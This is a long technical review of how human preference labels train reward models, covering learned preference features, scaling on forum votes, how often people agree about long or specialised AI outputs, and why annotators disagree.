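Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, learned the features from the data instead of choosing them in advance. For each pair of responses, they used a language model to turn both into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each difference using a few features from a larger set. They used another language model to describe each feature based on examples of it, with descriptions such as "uses emojis". Finally, they used a regression to estimate how each feature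 affects people's choices.

Movva and colleagues used 32 features for each of seven data sets, with about four active in a typical pair. They measured predictions by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sparse features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same kind of data. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of this work, found that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the signal.

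Increasing the number of features to 128 did not improve the predictions, so having too few features of this kind doesn't fully explain the missing third. The sparse features achieved 84% of what a regression on the full embeddings could, so much of the missing third was absent from the embeddings themselves. A reward model evidently uses information about the responses that a general-purpose embedding leaves out.

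These outputs were short. Movva and colleagues removed conversations longer than 2,048 tokens, which were less than 1% of the data. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers. They note that very long responses may need more than four active features per pair, because such responses can differ in more ways. If two reports differ in 20 ways, a single label gives less information about each difference.

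Each set of 32 weights also describes only one data set. Voters on Reddit liked informality and jokes, while annotators comparing answers from a general assistant disliked them. In another data set, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower, even though three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves at the political centre or left. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and found that sustainability wasn't relevant to what the users had asked. A reward model for all kinds of request therefore has to learn each weight's value and when it applies, which could take many more than 32 parameters.

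Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, looked for features in the internal representations of reward models. For each of 550,000 preference pairs, they subtracted the representation of the rejected response from that of the preferred one. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these differences vary most. This gave one direction per dimension of the representation, or 2,048 for the smaller model and 4,096 for the larger one.

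The leading direction on its own did as well as a scoring layer trained on all the pairs. On RewardBench, a benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning responses, its accuracy was 73.5% with the smaller model, against 73.3% for the scoring layer, and 86.9% with the larger model, against 86.2%. Both models were already reward models before Luo and colleagues started, so earlier training had probably built a strong direction for "what people prefer" into their representations. The result suggests that preferences are almost one-dimensional, but it would be more surprising in a language model that had not been trained on preference pairs.

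Other directions were better at predicting particular tastes. In the smaller model, one direction predicted preferences about humour with 96.4% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for the trained scoring layer. Luo and colleagues picked the best of 100 directions for each quality, and some of these test sets had fewer than 100 pairs, so the figures are too high, but luck alone would not produce a result close to 96%. Most of the strong directions were among the first 40. For chat responses, one number may be enough to predict the average choice, and a few dozen may be enough to describe the main ways tastes differ.

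### Fifteen million votes from internet forums

If too few comparisons were the main obstacle, collecting far more should help. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, tried this with 15 million preference pairs from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. Each pair consists of two answers to the same question, and the one with more net votes is treated as preferred. The data total about 30 billion tokens, or 2,000 per pair, so the average answer was probably shorter than 1,000 tokens.

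Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese company Alibaba, trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and showed each one every pair once. As training went on, they measured the loss on 12 test sets from other sources. The results depended on what the test required:

| Kind of test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting flawed answers (3 sets) | Steady gains | Steady gains | Steady gains |
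| Picking the objectively correct answer (6 sets) | No gains | Weak gains on two sets, losses on some harder ones | Gains on all six |
| Predicting subjective preferences (3 sets) | No trend | No trend | No trend |

The flawed answers contained inserted factual errors, were off-topic, or were incomplete. The loss on these sets followed a power law (each doubling of the data reduced it by about the same proportion). The objective sets covered mathematics, code, general knowledge and following instructions. Only the largest model showed the full gains there, presumably because a reward model must be able to identify correct answers before it can learn to prefer them. The subjective labels came from users of Chatbot Arena (a website where people compare chatbots), trained annotators, and GPT-4. On these sets the loss soon levelled off or rose.

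An experiment with less data supports the idea that preferences in different fields have a shared structure. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs taken only from Stack Exchange's mathematics forum, and compared it with one trained on the same number of pairs from the whole site. The mathematics model predicted the choices of Chatbot Arena users with 62.9% accuracy, and the general model with 62.8%. The two were also within 3 points of each other on three other benchmarks. A model trained on Reddit votes was only 55.1% accurate on the Chatbot Arena choices. People evidently reward some of the same qualities in mathematics answers and chatbot responses, but the overlap is modest, since 62.9% is only 13 points better than guessing.

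Wang and colleagues attribute the flat curve on subjective tests to style. Early in training, the models relied on length even more than the human voters did. Their accuracy was already 82% where voters had preferred the longer answer, but it started at 57% and improved slowly where voters had preferred the shorter one. With more training and more parameters, the models relied less on style. Many Chatbot Arena users and GPT-4 favour long, heavily formatted responses, so a model that stops rewarding these may predict their choices less well, even as it gets better at judging content.

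To test this, Wang and colleagues adjusted the scores for length, lists, headings and bold text. After the adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one, with a slight exception on GPT-4's labels. Best-of-n results also fit this explanation. Reward models chose the best of 256 responses, and two model judges evaluated the winners. According to the judge whose instructions asked for concise answers, the reward models kept improving until about 10 million training pairs. The other judge's instructions did not mention concision, and by its ratings the largest reward model performed best after only 600,000 pairs.

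But style can't be the whole explanation. Even after the adjustment, more training data did not improve predictions on the subjective sets, which Wang and colleagues call an open question. The adjustment also barely changed the results for the trained annotators, whose curve was flat too. Wang and colleagues suspect that forum voters and the people who supplied the subjective labels differ in other, unmeasured ways. The curve could also be flat because the labels are noisy, which would keep the loss above a certain level however good the model is.

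Another experiment helps separate a lack of data from these other causes. Wang and colleagues trained 72-billion-parameter reward models on three ordinary preference data sets of very different sizes, starting either from scratch or from the model already trained on the forum votes. The accuracies below are for predicting Chatbot Arena users' choices, adjusted for style.

| Preference pairs | Without forum training | With forum training |
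|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| 100,000 | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| 800,000 | 68.1% | 68.9% |

The 15 million forum votes added 1 or 2 points, while replacing the smallest preference data set with the largest added 3. Pairs that resemble the choices being predicted seem to help far more than forum votes.

Even those 3 points are a small gain for more than a hundred times as much data. Under the square-root rule of Zhu and colleagues, a hundredfold increase should cut the error in the weights by a factor of ten. If that error had caused most of the wrong predictions, most of them should have disappeared, but the model still got almost a third of the pairs wrong. The comparison is rough, because the three data sets differ in quality as well as size, and some of the labels came from GPT-4. Still, it suggests that something other than the number of comparisons limits these models, such as disagreement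 among the people choosing or qualities that the models don't represent. Wang and colleagues take a similar view, and expect progress on subjective qualities to come more from better ways of collecting and modelling people's judgements than from more forum data.

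## How often do people agree about long and specialised work?

Disagreement between people limits how accurate a reward model can be. For short work, such as InstructGPT's answers and the summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, two people agree on which of two outputs is better a little under three-quarters of the time.

Published figures for how often people agree about long or technical work run from about 55% to 94%. Much of that range comes from how researchers count ties, how different the two outputs are, and what question the judges answer. Length and technical difficulty could also lower agreement, because they give readers more to weigh up and more to miss.

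### A day's work, judged by professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks that professionals in 44 occupations based on their own work. These professionals had 14 years of experience on average. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average, and the result can be a document, spreadsheet, slide deck or design file. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared an AI system's work with a human expert's. They had the request and its reference files, but no labels showing who had made what. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

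Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict H as 1 if the professional preferred the AI's work, 0 if they preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two professionals is then the average of

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

so a tie from one and a choice from the other count as half an agreement. The result was 70.8%. An automated grader that OpenAI built on its model GPT-5 agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time. It did worse on the work of OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own outputs.

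So professionals comparing a day's work agreed about as often as contractors comparing short answers. But the 70.8% is an average over AI models of different strength, and agreement was highest for the weakest models, partly because their work was easier to tell apart from the human expert's. Chance also explains part of the higher agreement, since two people who each picked the human's work 80% of the time, at random, would agree on 68% of comparisons.

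Patwardhan and colleagues did not correct their agreement figure for chance. It corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42 if chance agreement was 50%, but 0.27 if chance agreement was 60%. Some graders may also have recognised the AI's work, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders who shared a dislike of AI writing would then agree more often for reasons unrelated to quality.

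### How ties count

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, found only 55.0% agreement between experts about AI-written reports on computer science research. They hired five experts, four of them with doctorates. For each question, an expert spent 45 to 50 minutes reading three reports and ranked them gold, silver and bronze by personal preference, with ties allowed. Two experts ranked the reports for each of 200 questions, which gives 600 pairs of reports.

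This measure is stricter than GDPval's because it counts a tie from one expert and a choice from the other as a full disagreement. Hwang and colleagues add that half credit for these cases would raise agreement to 82.9%. That can't be right, because half credit on all of the remaining 45% of pairs would raise it to only 77.5%. The figure makes sense if they gave full credit instead. In that case, the experts made opposite choices on about 17% of pairs and only one of them declared a tie on 28%, so half credit would raise agreement to about 69%.

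Ties matter just as much in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a benchmark that gives AI agents real freelance projects. Evaluators compared two AI systems' work on a project and could prefer either one or call it a tie. Two evaluators gave the same verdict 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, but made opposite choices only 5.9% of the time. In the remaining cases, one evaluator called a tie and the other had a preference.

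| Output | A tie and a choice count as disagreement | As half an agreement | As agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific reports | 55% | about 69% | 83% |
| Freelance projects | 57% | about 75% | 94% |
| Professional work in GDPval | not given | 71% | not given |

If a tie paired with a firm choice gets half credit throughout, agreement on the scientific reports is only about 2 points lower than on the professional work. Half credit is also the closest match to studies that force a choice, because someone who sees no difference and tosses a coin will agree with a firm choice half the time. It gives slightly higher agreement than a forced choice would, because two people who both declare a tie get full credit, while two coin-tossers would agree only half the time.

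### Close pairs and obvious ones

Agreement also depends on which systems are compared. Hwang and colleagues had experts compare reports from six AI systems. The experts agreed on 73.1% of pairs from the best and worst systems, but on 55.3% of pairs from the best two. If the systems appeared equally often, each figure comes from about 40 pairs, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. GDPval supports the same conclusion with more data, since agreement there was highest for the weakest models.

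In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), two Korean speakers scored each answer from 1 to 5, using a rubric and a reference answer. They gave the same score 52.2% of the time. They agreed most often on the worst answers, and agreement fell steadily towards the best ones. People seem to find it easier to agree that an answer is bad than on how good it is.

This makes agreement rates hard to compare over time. As AI systems improve, their outputs may differ less, and agreement could fall even if the tasks and judges stay the same. It also makes the 71.4% agreement that Lv and colleagues found for research reports more impressive, because they kept the two best reports for each request.

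### Research ideas

In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied untested research proposals. They gave AI systems the titles and abstracts of the papers cited by a real study and asked for a new method. A panel of 105 computer science researchers then compared pairs of proposals in their own areas, without knowing which systems had written them. To judge overall quality, they chose the idea they would be more willing to invest time and resources in. When at least two researchers judged the same pair, as happened for 3,888 pairs, they agreed 56.8% of the time. Agreement on novelty, feasibility, significance and specificity was slightly lower.

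The researchers judging the proposals probably didn't disagree mainly because the proposals in each pair were similar in quality. Chen and colleagues drew pairs at random from 24 systems of very different strength, and based on their ratings, the best system would beat the worst about 97% of the time. The judges also had little to check the proposals against, since the only sure way to find out whether an idea works is to try it.

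Next to the 56.8%, Chen and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, which would normally indicate fairly good agreement. The two numbers don't fit together. Correcting for chance lowers an agreement rate, so alpha should be below 0.568 unless it gives partial credit for near misses, such as a tie and a choice. But ties made up only 10.6% of the verdicts, and the rest were split almost equally between the two proposals. Two researchers choosing at random in these proportions would give the same verdict 41% of the time, or 50.6% with half credit for ties. The alpha is then

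1 − (0.432 / 0.589) = 0.27

if the 56.8% counts only identical verdicts, and

1 − (0.432 / 0.494) = 0.13

if it already includes half credit. Even the most generous partial credit gives an alpha of no more than 0.39. To reach 0.61, the researchers would have had to agree on roughly 77% to 81% of pairs. Perhaps Chen and colleagues calculated alpha on something other than single verdicts, such as averages over many of them. Either way, 56.8% is the better guide to how often two researchers prefer the same idea. Small pilots in biology and physics, with four experts each, gave a similar 54%.

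Judgements this noisy can still rank AI systems reliably. Chen and colleagues recalculated their ranking 200 times, each time using judgements from only half of the researchers, and the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.98 with the full one. Individual disagreements average out over thousands of comparisons. A reward model has a harder task, because it has to pick the better of two particular proposals.

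Lawyers may not agree much more often. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model produce legal work at three intended levels of quality, on tasks such as answering a legal brief and rewriting a clause in a client's favour. Practising lawyers chose the output with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. If the lawyers judged independently, two of them would agree on at least about 56% of pairs. They would agree more often if they tended to choose the output meant to be worse on the same pairs.

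### Accepting or rejecting work

The highest agreement on long work is in *Remote Labor Index*, where evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether an AI agent's work was as good as a human professional's. Almost all of this agreement could be chance. When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree 95% of the time.

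The benchmark's creators expect agreement to fall as AI systems produce more complex work. It should also fall once agents succeed more often, even if the evaluators' judgement stays the same, because they would agree less often by chance. If an agent succeeded on 40% of the projects, for example, chance agreement would be 52%, and the evaluators would probably agree much less often than before.

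Code review lets us compare two decisions about the same work. According to The Decoder, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 code changes written by AI. METR also included human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. LeadDev reports that the maintainers didn't know which changes were which, and that they approved only 68% of the human-written ones.

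This differs somewhat from two people disagreeing about the same thing, because the maintainers lacked the discussion that surrounded the original decision, and a project's standards can change. METR also used only changes the projects had accepted, so the 68% doesn't measure how often the maintainers would approve changes the projects had turned down.

### Questions with a right answer

Factual and clinical judgements are a useful comparison for preferences because they show how often qualified people disagree even when there is usually a right answer. They are not preferences themselves, because the judge's taste shouldn't affect the answer.

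In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) had oncologists answer questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The patients' records had a median of 55 documents each. Two oncologists independently answered each of 500 questions. The easiest questions required looking up one fact, such as whether the patient was taking a certain drug. The hardest required applying several criteria to the whole record, such as to decide whether the patient was eligible for a particular cell therapy. The chance column below can be calculated from the other two.

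| Type of question | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one fact | 83.3% | about 46% | 0.69 |
| Combine information from different times | 74.6% | about 37% | 0.60 |
| Apply criteria to the whole record | 61.4% | about 10% | 0.57 |

Raw agreement fell by 22 points, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell by only 0.12. Harder questions have more possible answers, so two oncologists are less likely to give the same one by chance. With 83 questions at the hardest level, the drop in kappa could also be due to chance. Two of the oncologists also answered questions about patients from a separate hospital database. Their kappa was almost the same at the two harder levels (0.74 and 0.73), though those levels had only 32 and 14 questions.

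Most of the disagreements were also minor. A senior haematologist found that 39% were equivalent answers in different forms and another 36% would not have changed a clinical decision. Only 8% were clinically significant. Raw agreement rates can therefore make experts look more divided than they are, especially when they write answers instead of choosing between two options.

Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026), in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, asked three biomedical experts whether AI-written answers stated certain claims, contradicted them or left them out. Dorm and Vesterbacka work for Redpine, which sells the search tool they were evaluating. The task is close to reading comprehension, yet agreement between the experts (alpha) was only about 0.5. It ranged from 0.75 for questions about sepsis to 0.20 for immunology, though the immunology figure rests on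 just 16 judged claims. All three experts labelled the shared questions in every field, including fields outside their own, so the range may reflect differences in their knowledge more than how contested each subject is.

In *MedSkillAudit*, Hou, Lao and colleagues (2026) had experts score 75 "skills" for medical research. These are reusable packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that help an AI system do a certain kind of task. Each skill got two scores from 0 to 100, with two people sharing the role of the first expert. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.30, so about 30% of the variation in scores came from differences between the skills, and the rest came from differences between the experts or from noise. This type of ICC falls if one expert always gives lower marks, even if both would rank the skills in the same order.

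The experts also sorted the skills into four categories, from ready for release to reject. They disagreed on only 1 of 15 skills for designing research protocols but on all 15 for academic writing. The protocol skills scored much higher on average (86 against 63), so agreement was greater on the better group. In the Korean result, raters agreed most about the worst answers, so low quality doesn't always make agreement easier.

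### The figures side by side

The table below also includes two studies of shorter texts. In *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators compared paragraph-length answers, and in *FrankenReport* (2026), people rated drafts of report sections.

| Study | Output and length or judging time | Who judged | Kind of judgement | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Short chatbot answers | Contractors | Preference | Raw agreement | 72.6% |
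| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Short summaries | A contractor and a researcher | Preference | Raw agreement | 72% |
| Fan and colleagues | Answers of about 245 words (English part) | Trained annotators | Closer to a reference answer, ties allowed | Kappa | 0.65 |
| *FrankenReport* | Drafts of one report section | Users | Rating | Alpha | 0.43 |
| Lv and colleagues | Research reports, 10–15 minutes per pair | Annotators with at least a master's degree | Preference, no ties | Raw agreement; kappa | 71.4%; 0.43 |
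| Hwang and colleagues | Scientific reports, 45–50 minutes per set of three | Five experts | Preference, ties allowed | Raw agreement | 55.0% (about 69% with half credit) |
| Chen and colleagues | Full research proposals | 105 researchers | Preference, ties allowed | Raw agreement | 56.8% |
| *Remote Labor Index* | Freelance projects, up to 30 minutes per comparison | Evaluators | Preference as a client, ties allowed | Raw agreement | 56.9% (about 75% with half credit) |
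| Patwardhan and colleagues | About seven hours' work, over an hour per comparison | Professionals | Preference, half credit for ties | Raw agreement | 70.8% |
| *Remote Labor Index* | Freelance projects, up to 20 minutes each | Evaluators | Accept or reject | Raw agreement | 94.4% |
| METR | Code changes | Project maintainers | Accept or reject | Match with the project's earlier acceptance | 68% |
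| Moll and colleagues | Answers from records with a median of 55 documents | Oncologists | Clinical question | Raw agreement; kappa | 83.3% to 61.4%; 0.69 to 0.57 |
| Dorm and Vesterbacka | AI answers to medical questions | Three biomedical experts | Whether the answer states a claim | Alpha | About 0.5 (0.20 to 0.75 by field) |
| Hou and colleagues | Packages of instructions for AI systems | Two experts | Score from 0 to 100 | ICC | 0.30 |

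### Does agreement fall with length?

The table gives little sign that length affects agreement. With ties counted in the same way, agreement is about 70% for short answers, research reports and work that takes a professional a day. But these studies differ in many other ways, which could easily hide a real effect of length. Comparisons within a single study are better evidence, but there are few of them.

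In *The Next Chapter* (2023), crowd workers rated stories for qualities such as coherence and interest. They agreed most about five-sentence stories and least about stories of more than 20 sentences. However, the short and long stories came from different collections, so subject or style could explain the difference in agreement.

In *A Novel ILP Framework for Summarizing Content with High Lexical Variety* (2018), crowd workers compared automatic summaries. Their choices matched the majority's 50.3% of the time for summaries of students' comments, 47.6% for reviews and 46.3% for news, while random clicking would have given 45.7%. One suggested explanation is that summaries of around 200 words are hard to compare. But 39 of the 160 workers failed a quality check, so many of them may have clicked at random. Both these older studies used texts far shorter than a research report.

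The myeloma questions are a slightly different test, because the amount of reading and the difficulty of the reasoning increased together. Raw agreement clearly fell, but the fall in kappa was small and uncertain.

Length might also increase agreement, because more text gives readers more evidence about which report is better. Suppose Report A is slightly better than Report B throughout, so that a reader who compares one passage from each has a 60% chance of preferring A's. Two such readers agree 52% of the time. If they instead compare 25 pairs of passages and choose the report that wins most of them, each has an 85% chance of choosing A, and they agree 74% of the time.

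This only works if the disagreement comes from random errors in judging each passage. If one reader cares mostly about citations and another about coverage, more text won't make them agree, and it may make both surer of opposite choices. Hwang and colleagues found such differences among their experts. Length could therefore raise or lower agreement, depending on why people disagree. The toy example also assumes that people read everything with equal care, which seems unlikely by the twentieth page of a report.

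### Does agreement fall with specialisation?

Agreement on specialised work also varies. Professionals in GDPval and researchers comparing proposals were both judging work in their own fields, but the professionals agreed about as often as InstructGPT's contractors, while the researchers agreed much less. In MedSkillAudit, agreement was much higher for protocol design than for academic writing, although every skill was for medical research. How specialised the work is seems to matter less than whether judges have something definite to check. A research protocol has to follow known rules of experimental design, whereas good academic writing is more a matter of taste. This explanation also fits the low agreement on research proposals, but none of these studies tested it directly.

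The judge's knowledge may matter more than the field. In *FrankenReport*, agreement was slightly higher when people knew the topic better or felt more confident. Hwang and colleagues also had experts judge answers to questions the experts had written about their own research. Only one expert judged each answer, so the results can't show whether deeper knowledge makes people agree more. It could make them agree less if specialists belong to rival schools of thought or notice different flaws.

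### Training, instructions and other confounds

Researchers can raise agreement by telling judges what to look for. Fan and colleagues deliberately paired answers of similar quality to make the comparisons hard, yet their annotators reached a kappa of 0.65, compared with the 0.43 that Lv and colleagues got for research reports. Each annotator had a reference answer, checked which of its key points the two answers covered, and chose the more complete one or declared a tie. Annotators had to reach 90% consistency on 35 practice examples before they could start. Three other people with doctorates later followed the same instructions and matched the labels 83% of the time in English and 77% in Chinese.

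People in that study applied the same standard consistently, with a kappa of 0.65, but they might have preferred different answers without it. Labels based on a shared standard should be easier for a reward model to learn, but they may be a worse guide to what users want.

Some of the difference between the studies could come from the wording of the question alone. Evaluators for *Remote Labor Index* had to judge as a reasonable client would, to reduce the influence of personal taste. Chen and colleagues asked researchers which idea they themselves would invest in, and two researchers who agree about the merits of both ideas can still reasonably choose differently.

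Hwang and colleagues list four other studies in which experts compared AI-written research reports and answers. Three reported agreement of 68%, 68.4% and 84%. The fourth reported a kappa of 0.87, which corresponds to about 93% agreement if chance agreement is 50%. Hwang and colleagues found 55% in their own study, so agreement varies by almost 40 points for roughly the same kind of output. That is far more than any difference between short and long outputs in the table.

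None of the studies above changed the length of an output while keeping the judges, the requests and the difference in quality the same. A better test would have the same people compare pairs of short answers and pairs of long answers to the same requests, with no ties allowed. They would also need to judge some pairs twice, because someone who reverses their choice probably found the pair hard to judge, while two people who repeat opposite choices probably want different things.

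## Why do people disagree, and why do their own preferences shift?

Two people may choose different reports because one made a mistake, they want different things, or the request left something out and they made different assumptions about it. The labels look the same in all three cases, but the cause determines whether more labels would help.

Mistakes do little harm if annotators make them independently. Suppose each annotator has a 70% chance of choosing the better of two reports. A majority of three annotators then chooses it 78% of the time, and a majority of 11 chooses it 92% of the time. Even with one label per pair, independent mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of pairs. But when annotators share a mistake, adding more of them can make the majority more likely to be wrong. If a confident tone keeps annotators from noticing a wrong tax rate, so that each has a 70% chance of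 choosing the worse report, a majority of 11 chooses it 92% of the time.

Collecting more labels doesn't remove differences in taste. If 60% of readers want a short report and 40% want a long one, more labels help estimate that split more precisely, but a majority vote records only the preference for short reports.

People sometimes disagree because they interpret the same request differently. When comparing two explanations of inflation, one annotator may imagine a schoolchild reading them and another an economics student. The two might agree completely about what each reader needs. More labels won't reveal why they disagree, but stating the intended reader in the request could remove the disagreement.

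### Telling mistakes from tastes

Ordinary preference labels can't separate these causes, as Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* Suppose half of the annotators choose Report A and half choose Report B. Perhaps everyone's choice fluctuates at random, or perhaps there are two camps with firm and opposite views. It is also possible that nobody has a preference and people toss a mental coin because the form doesn't allow ties. A single anonymous choice from each person produces the same 50% in each case. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to ask the same person twice and let people declare ties:

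| Situation | Two people disagree | One person reverses their own choice | Ties, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices fluctuate at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two camps with firm views | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

More generally, Saravanan and colleagues show that

(how often two people disagree) − (how often one person reverses their own choice) = τ / 2

where τ measures stable disagreement. It is the variance between people in their average choice, with A counting as +1 and B as −1. The annotators in the study by Lv and colleagues disagreed on about 29% of pairs of research reports. If annotators who reread the same pairs reversed 20% of their choices, the difference would be 9 points, and just under a third of the disagreement would be stable.

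Someone can miss the same error twice, so a stable choice doesn't necessarily reflect taste. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make their preferences look more stable than they are.

Repeated judgements of long work also take a lot of time. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 single labels for each comparison, plus up to 64 repeated ones. At 12 minutes per reading, 512 labels for one pair of reports would take about 100 hours. But the formula also holds for averages over many pairs, so a developer could collect a few repeated labels on each of several hundred pairs and learn how much of the disagreement in the whole data set is stable, though not which pairs it comes from.

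### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for the causes of disagreement in two data sets of chatbot responses. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs and marked their preference as slight or significant, or declared a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators gave each response in about 12,000 pairs a score from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two scores in a pair counts as the preference. Agreement was low. Kappa, weighted to give partial credit for near misses, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

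Zhang and colleagues call a pair of responses diverging if annotators preferred opposite responses and at least one preference was more than slight. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2 and just over 30% in the two datasets combined. Some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

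They then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause | What the responses differ in | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Their reading of the request | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Use of paragraphs, lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
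| Aesthetic taste | Creative style | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much they assume the reader knows | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Caution about a possibly harmful request | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model says it is able to do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | One answers, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements and broken output | 14% | 24% |

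Careful people could disagree about which of two responses is better. For example, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discussed the considerations in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Another user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One response described what such a server is like, while the other began to play the part.

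Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified requests influenced over 75% of the disagreements, and they conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not annotators' mistakes. The percentages support this less strongly than they seem to, because the researchers inferred the causes by reading the responses. They could see that two responses differed in length, but that may not have been the reason for anyone's choice. Most pairs of chatbot responses differ in length, including pairs on which everyone agrees, so a better test would check whether such differences are more common in pairs on which annotators disagree. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other about the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6. Their results also don't show that the annotators would make the same choices again.

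Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models can identify where people disagree. Ideally, a reward model would give two responses similar scores when people are split and very different scores when they agree. The researchers used the score gap to predict which pairs people disagreed on. Ordinary reward models had an AUC between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance (0.5). Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's made little difference. In principle it should help, because a Bradley-Terry model that fits all the labels gives a split pair a probability near 50%, but the model evidently hadn't learned to predict which pairs would split people.

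A model judge had the same problem. The table shows how often it declared a winner:

| Annotators' preferences | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverged strongly | 76.0% | 65.0% |

So the judge partly recognised pairs that people consider equally good, but it was about as decisive on pairs that people strongly disagreed about as on clear ones.

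Zhang and colleagues got better results from reward models that predict a range of scores for each response. In predicting where people would disagree, these models reached an AUC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, with little or no loss in predicting which response people preferred. A reward model can therefore learn something about where people will disagree, but even at an AUC of 0.65 it is often wrong.

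### Twenty-five opinions on each response

Three or four annotators are too few to measure how divided people are about a single pair. If people in general are evenly split, three annotators will still all agree a quarter of the time. With 25 annotators, an even split would produce a result at least as lopsided as 20 to 5 only about four times in a thousand.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found that annotators often disagreed about responses to open-ended requests. They took 50 requests from real chatbot users, such as "Write a metaphor about time". For each request, annotators rated 15 responses from 1 to 5 and compared 10 pairs of responses. Each response and each pair received 25 labels, for a total of 31,250. For some pairs, the labels were spread almost evenly over all the available options.

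Jiang and colleagues then compared people's average ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four model judges. The correlation was weaker for responses that people rated as similar in quality and for those they disagreed about. They conclude that current models are poorly calibrated where several answers are about equally good.

Part of this result is arithmetic. When responses have nearly the same average rating, there is little variation left to predict, and chance differences between 25 ratings make up more of it. The most contested responses also tend to have similar averages, because ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 average 3. Correlations would therefore fall in both groups even for a model that was equally accurate everywhere. The drop shows that the models' scores are a poor guide for choosing among these responses, but not how much worse the models are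 at judging them.

During training, a reward model that gives one of two equally popular answers a higher score pushes the language model towards that answer. Jiang and colleagues found that language models already give very similar answers. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether reward models had caused this.

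### One score for two groups

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. This includes who the annotator is, their tastes, the reader they have in mind and any mistakes they make.

They give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. It can mention the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of its users come from high-income families and find this information a slight nuisance, while the other 20% need it badly. The values below are invented for illustration.

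| Students | Share of users | Value of including the information | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 80% | −1 | Leave it out |
| Low-income | 20% | +10 | Include it |

The reward model learns that students choose the answer without the information 80% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, that is a reward gap of 1.39 in favour of leaving it out. This score misrepresents both groups, since one always chooses that answer and the other never does. It also leads to the wrong policy if the aim is to do the most good on average, because including the information gives an average benefit of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 points per student.

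A choice doesn't show how much it matters to the person who makes it. *The Sign Estimator*, a paper on learning from people with different preferences, finds that the standard method gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. This isn't always bad, since, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, it could be dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

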